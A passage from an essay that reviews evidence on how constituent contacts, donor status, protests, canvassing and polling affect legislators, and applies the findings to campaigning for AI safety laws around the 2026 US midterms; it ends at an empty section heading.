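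Camp and colleagues also conclude that legislators respond to the same information when it comes from a nonpartisan legislative staffer, but their evidence for this is weak. Legislators whom the staffer briefed cosponsored 26.7% of the bills, against 16.3% in the control group, but by chance the staffer had drawn two popular bills more often. After adjustment for this, the gain was 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Zelizer ran with the same staffer a year earlier, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

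### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that voters and lobbyists supplied different information. The emails, the calls and the New Mexico survey showed legislators what their voters wanted, whereas the lobbyists explained how a programme worked and what it would cost. A legislator who has to win the next election can use information about what voters want even when details about a programme change nothing. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (2020) that is consistent with this. Calls from an interest group's staff did not raise support for its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

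The issues also differed in how settled they were. Michigan's anti-bullying bill had received little publicity, the parties had not taken clear positions, and its supporters did little other campaigning. In the northern state where Camp and colleagues ran three of their experiments, the measures were already heading for the floor. In 2018, dozens of colleges were lobbying for the same student aid, so the president's email was one of many messages on the issue.

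Another limitation is that the experiment measured tweets rather than votes. Legislators are expected to vote on a bill that reaches the floor, but they can ignore a request to tweet, and almost all did. A message that made a legislator slightly more favourable might change a close vote without producing a tweet.

Camp and colleagues raise a more general doubt, which statisticians call the "piranha problem". Party leaders, donors, lobbyists, journalists and voters all press legislators at the same time. These pressures cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same votes, so most attempts to influence a legislator must fail. Together with the small samples, this suggests that a typical campaign by constituents moves votes by well under 12 points, though probably by more than zero.

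### Emails about AI

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of every state legislator in the United States, more than 7,300 in all. They wanted to know whether stories would interest policymakers in a technical subject as much as expert information would (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*).

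Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned six versions of the email. Two told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls, describing the think tank and linking to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and geopolitical competition and the other stressed ethics. The stories included one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. All the emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December.

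Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between them is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 100 out of 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

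Engagement here meant clicking on a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. The experiment did not measure votes, and an office that reads about Williams's arrest may still oppose limits on facial recognition. Part of the difference in clicks may be due to the links themselves, since a story or fact sheet is more inviting than an organisation's home page. The emails were also sent before ChatGPT was released. They would probably achieve less today, because legislators now hear about AI often, and legislators in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more.

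Even so, a volunteer can reasonably choose whichever approach they write better. Citing evidence may matter more when the legislator disagrees. Surveys by Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes found that officials rated imaginary constituents who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. Bergan and two colleagues then showed elected local officials an imaginary email about the minimum wage. Officials thought the writer understood the issue better when the email summarised and cited a study, and they did not rate the writer lower in other ways. However, the survey measured only how officials rated a stranger, not how they would vote.

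### Whether donors get better meetings

A meeting gives a volunteer more time than a phone call, but someone in the lawmaker's office has to agree to it. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether being a donor helps people get one.

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action emailed 191 offices in the US House to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members were willing to attend, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described these members as donors, while the emails to the other 127 described them as constituents and did not mention money. The emails were otherwise identical.

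Donors met the representative or the chief of staff at 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for constituents. With the next rank of senior staff included, the figures were 18.8% (12 of 64 offices) and 5.5% (7 of 127). These are small numbers of meetings, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The main difference was in who attended, since donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting of some kind (48% of offices, compared with 43%).

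Better access did not visibly change policy. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine representatives became cosponsors during the experiment, the same share in each experimental group. Kalla and Broockman say this is too few to show much about whether access affected support for the bill. They also note that staff may have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the organization cared more about the bill.

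Earlier laboratory studies, which 50CAN summarises, suggested that money hardly mattered. When Michelle Chin asked 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff to fill in a mock diary, they favoured constituents but gave no significant advantage to political action committees. People may be more scrupulous when they know a researcher is watching than when they answer their ordinary email, which is one reason to trust the field experiment more.

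The emails never claimed that the visitors had given to that representative, so a gift to any campaign might have been enough. A small donor could truthfully mention past giving, but tying it to a request for a vote could amount to bribery. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, former Missouri state senator Jeff Smith found that contributions had no significant effect on policy, while constituent contacts seemed to have a substantial one. His study was not an experiment, so campaigns may have attracted more calls because they were already winning.

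### What 20 callers could achieve

Suppose an AI safety bill needs 51 votes in a state chamber of 100, and 20 people are willing to call their own legislator. The table gives the expected number of extra votes, which is the effect per legislator multiplied by the number of legislators who get calls. The middle column assumes an effect of 3 percentage points, roughly the largest consistent with the citizen advocate's result.

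| Where the callers live | Michigan estimate (12 points) | Small effect (3 points) | Null estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one district | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Three or so in each of seven districts | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0 |
| One in each of 20 districts | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The bottom row assumes that one call works as well as 22, the smallest number Bergan and Cole tested. The New Hampshire result makes the middle row more believable, because about three emails were enough there.

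An extra vote only matters if the bill would otherwise fall just short. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it would fail by exactly one vote, and a 5% chance for each larger shortfall up to five. The bill's chance of passing then rises by about 5 percentage points for each expected extra vote. Under the Michigan estimate, 20 callers in one district would add 0.6 points and 20 callers each in a different district would add about 12, while under the null estimate neither group would add anything.

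A closely divided chamber makes each vote more valuable but may also make votes harder to change, because the parties press their members to vote together. If 30% of Michigan's legislators were open to persuasion and calls won over 40% of those, that would produce the 12-point average. If only 10% were persuadable on the AI bill, the average effect would be 4 points, and callers in 20 random districts would gain an expected 0.8 votes. The organiser would do much better by finding callers in the ten undecided members' districts.

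At ten minutes a call, the callers spend a little over three hours in total, not counting the work of finding them, which a paid consulting firm did in Michigan. The effect per hour could therefore be very high for someone who already knows about a pending vote and much lower for whoever has to organise the other callers.

### Congress and contested AI bills

A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people, more than eight times as many as a member of the Michigan House. In 2013 congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week, so 20 calls over two weeks would have been about 1% of the total. But 20 calls could be all that an office hears about an obscure AI bill.

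Congressional staff sometimes count messages. When moderate Republicans were deciding whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, staff in one office sorted emails, calls and letters from constituents and estimated that most of these constituents opposed repeal. In an experiment by Butler, Karpowitz and Pope, which the Washington Monthly reported, about 1,000 letters went to nearly 500 state and federal legislative offices. The offices, however, responded more to people who wanted help with a problem than to people with a view on policy.

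Most of the evidence on how outside pressure affects votes in Congress comes from statistical models. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates that interest groups have a modest effect on roll-call votes, using campaign contributions as a proxy for lobbying contacts. This estimate is a weak basis for predicting how calls from ordinary voters would affect those votes.

AI bills also differ from the Michigan bill in ways that probably make calls less effective. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues, and AI companies now lobby hard on both state laws and federal preemption. The other side can also organise constituents, and their calls may cancel out the first group's. Even a bill that passes may be vetoed, as SB-1047 was.

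These are reasons to contact legislators earlier. Camp and colleagues think that lobbying may have more influence while legislators are still drafting or amending a bill, although their experiments took place too late in the process to test this. A constituent who wanted SB-53 to keep the outside audits it eventually lost had more to gain by contacting a legislator who could still keep them in the bill than by joining many others in calling before the final vote.

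### AI-written mail

Campaigners have traditionally treated a large number of letters as a sign of public concern because each letter took someone time to write. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) describes how technology had already weakened this signal by making large volumes of messages easy to produce. Lawmakers' offices could still spot many form letters by their repeated wording.

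Language models remove that clue. Writing a thousand different personal letters by hand would take more than 300 hours at 20 minutes each, but one person with a language model could produce them in an afternoon. The model could also add a citation to every letter, so staff can no longer take a citation as evidence that the writer has read the study. If staff cannot tell which letters took effort, they have reason to give all letters less weight, including honest ones.

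New Hampshire already shows how a large volume of messages can lose its influence on legislators. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* reports that about a quarter of public hearings had fewer than ten people register an opinion online, while 3% had more than 1,000. Legislators have told the organisation's staff that their colleagues disregard online submissions, and the House killed a bill that would have made committees report how public comments affected their recommendations. Yet in a New Hampshire experiment that Bergan published in 2009, about three emails each appeared to move legislators by 20 points.

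The old estimate may no longer apply to email. A constituent who uses AI to check facts or improve a draft can still include their address, explain how the bill affects them, and offer to talk. Phone calls are probably safer for now, although they can also be made with synthetic voices. A face-to-face meeting in the district office is the hardest to fake. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, after at most two emails, about 43% of offices agreed to some kind of meeting or call with people they knew only as constituents.

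## Studies of protest, public messages and voter persuasion

Protests and door-to-door canvassing mostly aim to change what voters think or do, in the hope that lawmakers will follow. Their effects are harder to measure than those of phone calls to legislators, because researchers can't assign protests to towns at random. Comparing places with and without protests can mislead, since people tend to protest where their cause is already popular.

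### Rain as a natural experiment

Bad weather partly solves the problem. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for US income tax returns, the Tea Party movement held rallies against taxes and government spending in 542 counties. The date was fixed whatever the weather, and fewer people turned out where it rained. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses these differences in turnout to estimate the rallies' effects.

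They counted a county as rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day, as 588 of the 2,758 counties in their data did. Wetter places may also differ politically, so they compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain in April. Rainy and dry counties had voted similarly before the rallies. In 2008, Republican House candidates won votes equal to 22.0% of the population in the rainy counties and 22.4% in the dry ones.

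By the November 2010 elections the two groups had moved apart. After adjustment for past votes and demographics, the Republican vote was 1.04 percentage points of the population higher in dry counties. To express this as an effect per protester, the researchers in essence divided one difference by another:

votes per extra protester = (extra votes in dry counties) / (extra protesters in dry counties)

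The estimate was 12.6 more Republican votes for each additional protester, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21. The 12.6 figure implies that dry weather raised attendance by about 0.083% of the population. In a county of 100,000 people, that means about 83 more protesters in April 2009 and 1,040 more Republican votes 19 months later.

The Democratic vote hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out extra Republicans more than they converted Democrats. Opinions also shifted. In an October 2010 survey, strong support for the Tea Party averaged 12% and was about 6 points higher in districts that had been dry.

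Members of Congress also responded. Representatives from dry districts scored 3 to 4 points higher in 2010 on the American Conservative Union's scale, which rates votes on selected bills from 0 to 100. The score covered 24 votes that year, so the difference is about one extra conservative vote per representative. Democrats from dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire. That increase is twice the overall retirement rate among Democrats (4.7%), so its exact size is unreliable.

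### How a wet afternoon could matter for 19 months

One theory of protest holds that politicians learn about public opinion from the size of a crowd. Madestam and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. A crowd that is small because of rain is no evidence of what local people believe, and any false impression it gave should have faded as polls and elections supplied better information. But the effect on representatives' votes did not fade between 2009 and 2010.

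News coverage does not fully explain the results either. Local papers in dry areas ran about one more Tea Party article each in the week of the rallies, 20–25% more than average, but the gap then mostly closed. It reopened around a few later events, such as the 2010 rallies.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there. Other researchers found through interviews that many local Tea Party groups began with organisers who had first met at a rally. These groups then recruited, raised money and got out the vote. The national totals in the study imply that every 100 protesters in 2009 led to about six more local organisers, 38 more protesters the following year, and $190 in donations to one Tea Party committee.

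The vote total published by Madestam and colleagues doesn't quite match their other figures. They estimate that the rallies, which drew 440,000 to 810,000 protesters, produced 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes nationwide. That is about seven votes per protester, but they say they used their estimate of 12.6, which would give 5.5 to 10.2 million.

### Where the rain method can fail

The figure of 12.6 votes is valid only if rain affected later votes solely by keeping people away from the rallies. Madestam and colleagues point out that people who stood in the rain may also have gone home less enthusiastic, and that reporters may have skipped wet rallies whatever their size. If half of the difference in votes came from such effects, an extra protester would have added about six votes, though the total effect of the rallies would be the same.

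Mellon makes a broader objection in *Rain, rain, go away*. Other researchers have used weather to study the effects of many different causes. If rain does change all those things, it can affect an election in many ways besides through protest. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and lists 194 possible violations of the assumption that weather affects the outcome only through the cause being studied.

Neighbouring counties also get the same rain, so the 2,758 counties are not all independent tests. If votes also follow regional patterns, a band of rain can line up with a political trend by chance. In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) found that standard tests could report a non-existent effect up to 99% of the time.

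Madestam and colleagues tested for both problems by repeating their analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. If rain affected votes in ways unrelated to the rallies, or if regional patterns produced the result, these days should often have shown effects as large as the real one. For Republican votes, 9.1% of them did. By the ordinary statistics, an effect that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the evidence is much weaker than it first appears, though still suggestive. The evidence that rain kept protesters at home is stronger, since only 1.0% of the other days showed as large an effect.

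### Which protest studies survive scrutiny

In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens looked for natural experiments on the real-world effects of protest and found five. The table gives a main estimate from each. The figures for the Women's March and Earth Day are rescaled to be comparable with a rainy or dry day.

| Protest | Source of chance variation | Estimated effect of more protest | Dickens's judgement |
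|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Rain | Republican vote share up 1.6 points | High quality |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Rain | Pro-environment attitudes up 0.9 points (not significant) | High quality |
| Women's March, 2017 | A mix of weather measures | Women candidates' vote share up 2.5 points | Medium quality |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Rain | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Left out of the combined estimate |
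| Violent protests, April 1968 | Rain | Democratic share of the white vote down 5.6 points | Medium quality |

Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter study because it failed the kind of check that the Tea Party study mostly passed. The Black Lives Matter study tested nine periods without large protests, and in six of them rain appeared to have a significant effect on the 2020 vote. Rain in the two weeks from April 29, about a month before the protests, seemed to have nearly as large an effect as rain during them. The researchers suggest this is because a wet spring often leads to a wet early summer, but Dickens was not persuaded.

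The Women's March study has a different weakness. Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. This method may be sound, but it raises the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real one.

Dickens combined the Tea Party and Women's March estimates of vote share per protester. On average, when an extra 1% of the population protested, the favoured side's vote share rose by 12 points, with a standard error of 4. Adding the Black Lives Matter estimate, which he trusts less, lowers the average to about 8 points. He also calculated that if an equal number of studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the 12-point figure would fall to 6.4 points and no longer be statistically significant.

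Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts, and less sure how far the results generalise. He discloses that he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and that he wanted to find that protests work. His judgement that some large, peaceful protests change votes seems fair. The average of 12 points is much less reliable because it depends on two studies of famous movements.

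### Fourteen protest waves, one clear effect

Researchers tend to study famous movements, which may have been unusually successful. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) avoids much of this problem by examining 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to climate change. It compares tweets, Google searches and opinion surveys before and after each wave began, and counties with more and less protest. One survey interviewed about 1,000 adults every day for a year and a half, so even fairly small shifts in opinion should have been detectable.

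Protests reliably drew attention online, but that attention returned to its previous level within two weeks. Most waves of protest had effects close to zero on policy views and voting intentions. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Views on racial discrimination became more liberal and support for Democrats rose, although the estimated effect on voting depended on the method used.

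Crowd size does not explain the exception. The Women's March of January 2017 drew more than 4 million people within two weeks, more than Black Lives Matter did in the same data, but had no consistent effect on political attitudes. Gethin and Pons suggest that exceptional media coverage may explain the difference. The video of Floyd's death could also have changed minds without any protests, and a national before-and-after comparison cannot separate the video's effect from that of the protests.

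These results are hard to reconcile with the Tea Party study. Organisation may explain part of the difference. Gethin and Pons describe many recent movements as spontaneous and without stable leadership, whereas Tea Party rallies produced local groups that worked on the next election. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a movement could bring out more of its own voters in particular districts, or help women candidates in both parties, without changing average opinion. The Tea Party may also have been a rare success, or the rainfall study may have overestimated its effect.

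The evidence from 14 protest waves is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether to join a future protest, because the researchers did not select the waves for success. But all 14 were on the political left and each reached at least 220 counties, so they provide little evidence about a small movement with supporters in both parties.

Protests may influence laws even when they don't change public opinion. *Protest and State Policy Agendas* compared the gun-control marches that followed the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, with the progress of state bills between 2017 and 2019. States with more marches were more likely to advance and pass gun-control bills, but the marches did not appear to discourage laws that loosened gun control. The study is observational, so the shooting and existing local support for gun control could have produced both the marches and the laws.

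### Disruption and violence

The best-known evidence that protest tactics matter comes from Wasow's 2020 study of the 1960s civil rights movement, one of the five studies Dickens reviewed. In counties that were at least 90% white, being near a peaceful Black-led protest was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the Democratic share of the presidential vote, while being near a violent one was associated with a fall of 2.2 to 5.4 points.

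Organisers chose where to hold the peaceful protests, so the first of these results could reflect places that were already becoming more Democratic. Wasow could use rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests. After the murder of Martin Luther King on April 4, 1968, violence broke out in 137 places, and less often where it rained. The violence reduced the Democratic vote share that November by an estimated 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rain earlier or later in April had no such relationship with the vote. Wasow's simulations suggest that without the violence, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey would probably have beaten Richard Nixon.

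The estimated loss of 5.6 points has a confidence interval from under 1 point to about 10. Dickens still found the difference between violent and peaceful protest too large to be due to chance.

Recent US movements show a similar pattern. In a revised version of *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), Gethin and Pons report that protests generally caused no backlash unless they turned violent. They also propose that protests which break rules achieve more than orderly ones, citing the Black Lives Matter protests, which were confrontational and led to more legislative activity on racial issues. One movement is weak evidence for this, especially since it also differed from the others in its cause and media coverage.

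Laboratory studies avoid some of these complications because researchers can randomly assign what people read. According to Dickens, a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues found that people who read news articles about nonviolent protests became more supportive of the cause. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. An effect of 0.22 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 59th. Participants were asked to read the articles, so a headline seen in passing would probably have less effect.

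Activists disagree about tactics that fall between a permitted march and a riot, such as blocking a road or breaking a window. These tactics may make the whole movement look unreasonable, but they may also help its moderates, because a group asking for safety tests looks mild beside one that breaks into a data centre. Wasow's comparison cannot show which effect is stronger, because it measured votes for a party rather than support for different groups within a movement. The evidence gives AI campaigners good reason to avoid violence, in addition to the moral reasons, but it offers much less guidance on whether to hold a sit-in outside an AI company's office.

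### Whether protest reduces the harm itself

Most protest studies measure only votes or opinions, but the Earth Day study, which Dickens describes, looked at physical harm. On April 22, 1970, people across the United States held events to demand environmental protection. Places where it rained that day had higher rates of birth defects in the 1980s, consistent with rain having weakened local demand for clean air and water. Rain on other days did not predict birth defects.

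The link between the weather and birth defects is statistically strong, but how one led to the other is less clear. Of five pollutants, only carbon monoxide showed a significant difference, and Dickens thinks that result may be a false positive. The effect took a long time to appear. The change in attitudes was concentrated among people who were under 20 on the first Earth Day, many of whom could not vote for years. If the important decisions about AI come within the next decade, an effect this slow would come too late to influence them.

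Climate campaigners cite more direct evidence. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) describes a study that found lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007 in US states with more climate protests, after controlling for residents' ideology. The fund pays for climate activism, and the study is observational. A state that depends on coal mining, for example, is likely to have both high emissions and few climate marches.

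Neither kind of pollution is a close match for AI. A factory, like the shops in the under-age drinking trials, has neighbours who can put pressure on it, but protesters at a rally in Ohio have no local AI developer to influence. They would have to work through Congress, the state legislature or national publicity.

### Persuading voters directly

Instead of marching, a volunteer can knock on doors or make calls for a candidate. Researchers can run true experiments on this by contacting some voters and not others. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

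Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and by the last weeks they have heard the main arguments. Campaign contact can persuade voters long before election day, but the effect has usually worn off by the time they vote. It can also persuade them when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the campaign puts great effort into finding the voters who care about it.

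Persuasion is more common in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so the party label doesn't help voters choose, and many voters know little about the candidates. Ballot measures have no party label. A conversation can therefore give voters information they lack. Someone who wants to help a candidate with a good record on AI should probably volunteer in the primary, where campaigns also spend a lot per vote.

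Better targeting can also help. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes how the canvassing group Working America ran small experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters it could persuade, then focused on similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. At five conversations an hour, a canvasser would gain one extra vote about every three and a half hours. Few volunteers could run such experiments themselves, so most would have to join a campaign that does.

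The finding of zero effect applies to whom people vote for and leaves open whether contact makes them more likely to vote. The Tea Party rallies appear to have worked mainly by raising turnout. This suggests that AI campaigners would do better to remind people already worried about AI to vote, especially in a primary, before trying to persuade people who aren't. The reminder helps only if those voters know which candidate shares their concern.

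The same research gives reason for caution about tests of AI messages. Reading a sentence about AI and jobs, or about losing control of AI, may raise survey respondents' support for regulation. But if researchers measure that support only minutes later, the effect may fade, as the effects of early campaign contacts did. A useful test would ask the same people again weeks later, preferably after they had also heard the industry's reply.

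### What one more person adds to an AI protest

The Tea Party estimate of 12.6 votes per protester would be far too optimistic for an AI march. If one protest wave in 14 works as well as the Tea Party rallies seem to have done, and the rest achieve nothing, an extra protester adds about 0.9 votes on average. Many of those votes would be in districts where the result is not close.

It is also unclear whom the extra voters would support. Tea Party rallies in 2009 stood to help Republicans, because nearly all of the movement's favoured candidates were Republicans. AI regulation divides both parties, so a protester who wants to vote on the issue may find that neither candidate has said much about it, or that both say the same thing.

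None of the studies of mass movements observed the effect of one person, which is another limitation. Rain changed attendance by dozens or hundreds of people at a time, and the researchers divided the total effect by the number of people. This average is a good guide to the value of one more protester only if each adds about the same amount. If a local paper sends a reporter only when at least 100 people turn up, the 41st person adds no coverage and the 100th adds all of it. Someone with no idea how many others are coming can still reasonably use the average, but it would mislead a member of a small group who knows that about 40 people will come.

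People who stay home when it rains are probably less committed than those who protest regardless, and Madestam and colleagues suggest that such moderates may have more influence on their neighbours. If so, a first-time protester with no connection to AI adds more to a protest's effect than the average participant, and a veteran campaigner adds less.

In a small movement, an extra protester may matter most as a recruit. At the Tea Party rate of six new organisers per 100 protesters, a march of 50 people would produce three, enough to take a local AI group from four active members to seven. That rate may not hold for a smaller and less popular cause. A protester who goes home without talking to anyone adds little to recruitment. Collecting names and holding a meeting the following week are easy ways for organisers to improve their chances of gaining recruits.

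The same reasoning suggests that signing an online petition does less than attending a protest. A signature, like a form letter, is a weak sign of concern, and signers don't meet each other. Signing is still worth the few seconds it takes, especially if the organisers later invite signers to contact a legislator about a particular bill.

If a thousand people join a boycott such as QuitGPT and each cancel a $20 monthly subscription, the company loses $240,000 a year. But it may replace those customers without changing how it tests its models. A boycott with a specific demand, such as publishing a safety report before each release, at least gives the company a way to win them back.

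## Surveys of voters and legislators on AI

Reminding people who are worried about AI to vote, or telling a legislator about them, only helps if there are enough of them and AI affects how they vote. Surveys are a good way to find out how many people are worried, but a poorer guide to salience (how much an issue affects people's votes). They also cannot show whether a law would change what AI developers do.

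### What voters think of AI

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of US voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, 2026). Adults in general were more evenly split a month earlier, when 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Half said it was good for them personally.

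It is less clear that opinion worsened during the year. An NBC poll in March, covered by The Washington Times (2026), found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, about ten points below the share with a negative view in the exit poll. But 37% of voters called AI good for society in November 2025, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, lower than the 42% of adults who did so eleven months later. The questions and samples differed, so neither comparison shows a reliable trend.

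Opinion on data centres seems to have moved further. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which 44% supported building them and 42% opposed it. In a 2026 poll, 64% did not think it was good to build them "at a rapid rate". The word "rapid" probably raised that figure, since people who would accept slower construction could also object.

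### What people are worried about

Voters who dislike AI may be worried about electricity bills, job losses or human extinction. In the October ABC poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. That is still a large share, but campaigners against catastrophic risk cannot assume that everyone who fears for their job will support them.

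Opposition to data centres has even less to do with AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% utility costs, and 13% distrust of AI or the industry. A legislator can satisfy most of these people by keeping a data centre out of the district, even if the developer builds it elsewhere and doesn't change how it tests its models.

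Answers also depend on whether the question mentions a cost. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, 37% supported a local data centre. Nearly a third of these supporters changed their minds if it would cost local households $5 a month. At $50 a month, only a third of the original supporters still backed it, or about 12% of all respondents. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The reported question mentioned no cost, so support for a specific law might be much lower.

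### How much AI weighs in votes

Over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and about as many of the cost of living, according to CBS News' overview of the exit poll (2026). Voters could name several major factors, so naming data centres did not mean ranking them above other issues.

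AI ranks lower when pollsters compare it with a long list of issues. It came 11th of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). A poll in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* found that new AI laws were a high priority for about half as many voters as the cost of living. In Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), AI was 18th in a list of 22 issues, apparently ordered by priority. *Navigator Update 6.3.26* (2026) reported that Americans gave "government weaponization" a higher priority than Iran, foreign affairs and AI combined.

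The last row below uses the exit-poll figures in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026).

| What pollsters asked | Result for AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Were AI data centres a major factor in your vote? | Over half | Cost of living: about 90% |
| How important is AI to your vote? | 44% "very important" | Economy: 84% |
| Should new AI laws be a high priority for Congress? | About 40% | Cost of living: about 80% |
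| Which one issue matters most? | None reported | Economy: 39% |

The six issues reported in the last row (the economy, democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime) add up to 100%, so voters were probably choosing from those six alone. If so, the results don't show how important voters thought AI was. The networks' exit-poll results also aren't independent of one another. According to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026), one firm, SSRS, ran the exit polls for a consortium that included the major television networks.

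None of these questions measures how many people would vote differently because of AI, which is what a candidate needs to know. A lifelong Democrat can call AI very important and still vote for the Democratic candidate, whatever that candidate's views on AI.

### Why popular rules may not become law

Suppose a share f of voters supports an AI safety bill and everyone else opposes it. If a share a of the supporters and a share b of the opponents would decide their vote on this issue, a legislator who backs the bill gains, as a share of all voters,

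f × a − (1 − f) × b

Suppose 70% of voters support an AI bill and 30% oppose it, but only 1% of supporters would choose a candidate based on it, compared with 5% of opponents. A legislator who backs the bill gains 0.7% of voters and loses 1.5%, so opposing it is safer despite its popularity. If the share of supporters who would vote based on the bill rises to 3%, backing it gains 2.1% and becomes safer, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

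In a district with 300,000 voters, that increase means 4,200 more people voting on AI, far more than a few volunteers could recruit. But legislators cannot observe *a* directly and have to guess it from what they hear, so organised citizens on either side of a bill may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. This may be why a few emails seemed to matter in New Hampshire.

Legislators who want to act may still be unable to pass a bill. A federal bill has to get through both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto, so opponents have several chances to block or weaken it. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (Voice of the People, 2026) reports bipartisan agreement on over a dozen issues that Congress has not resolved, including the risks of AI. Voice of the People chose policies that had already won bipartisan support in earlier surveys, so the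 results probably exaggerate how much voters agree overall.

Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told reporters after the election that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the AI industry's spending. His prediction may prove right, but he opposes the industry's position.

### What congressional staff think voters want

In April 2026, 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The 6% cannot be compared directly with the 44% in the Pew survey, because only the staff had to choose three issues.

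However, the staff badly misjudged another issue. Only 5% of them chose voting rights or protecting democracy, but 32% of voters in the November exit poll named democracy as their top concern, second only to the economy. Some voters' priorities may have changed in those six months, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The staff could have overlooked AI in the same way.

The New Mexico experiment is better evidence that legislators misjudge their districts, because local survey results changed their votes, which would have been unlikely if they had already known what constituents wanted. Neither piece of evidence shows how much legislators misjudge opinion on AI safety. Still, an advocacy group that can afford a poll should probably ask about a specific bill in an undecided legislator's district, since there are already many national polls on AI.

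### What state legislators thought before ChatGPT

In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI for their paper *How New Issues Become Polarized*, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate AI and about its use by the police and the military.

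| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a gap between the parties is roughly 16 to 18 points. The last three gaps are too large to be due to chance. For the first two, the true difference could be zero or more than 20 points. Under 2% of the legislators invited replied, and those who already cared about AI were probably more likely to reply.

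### How AI bills became partisan

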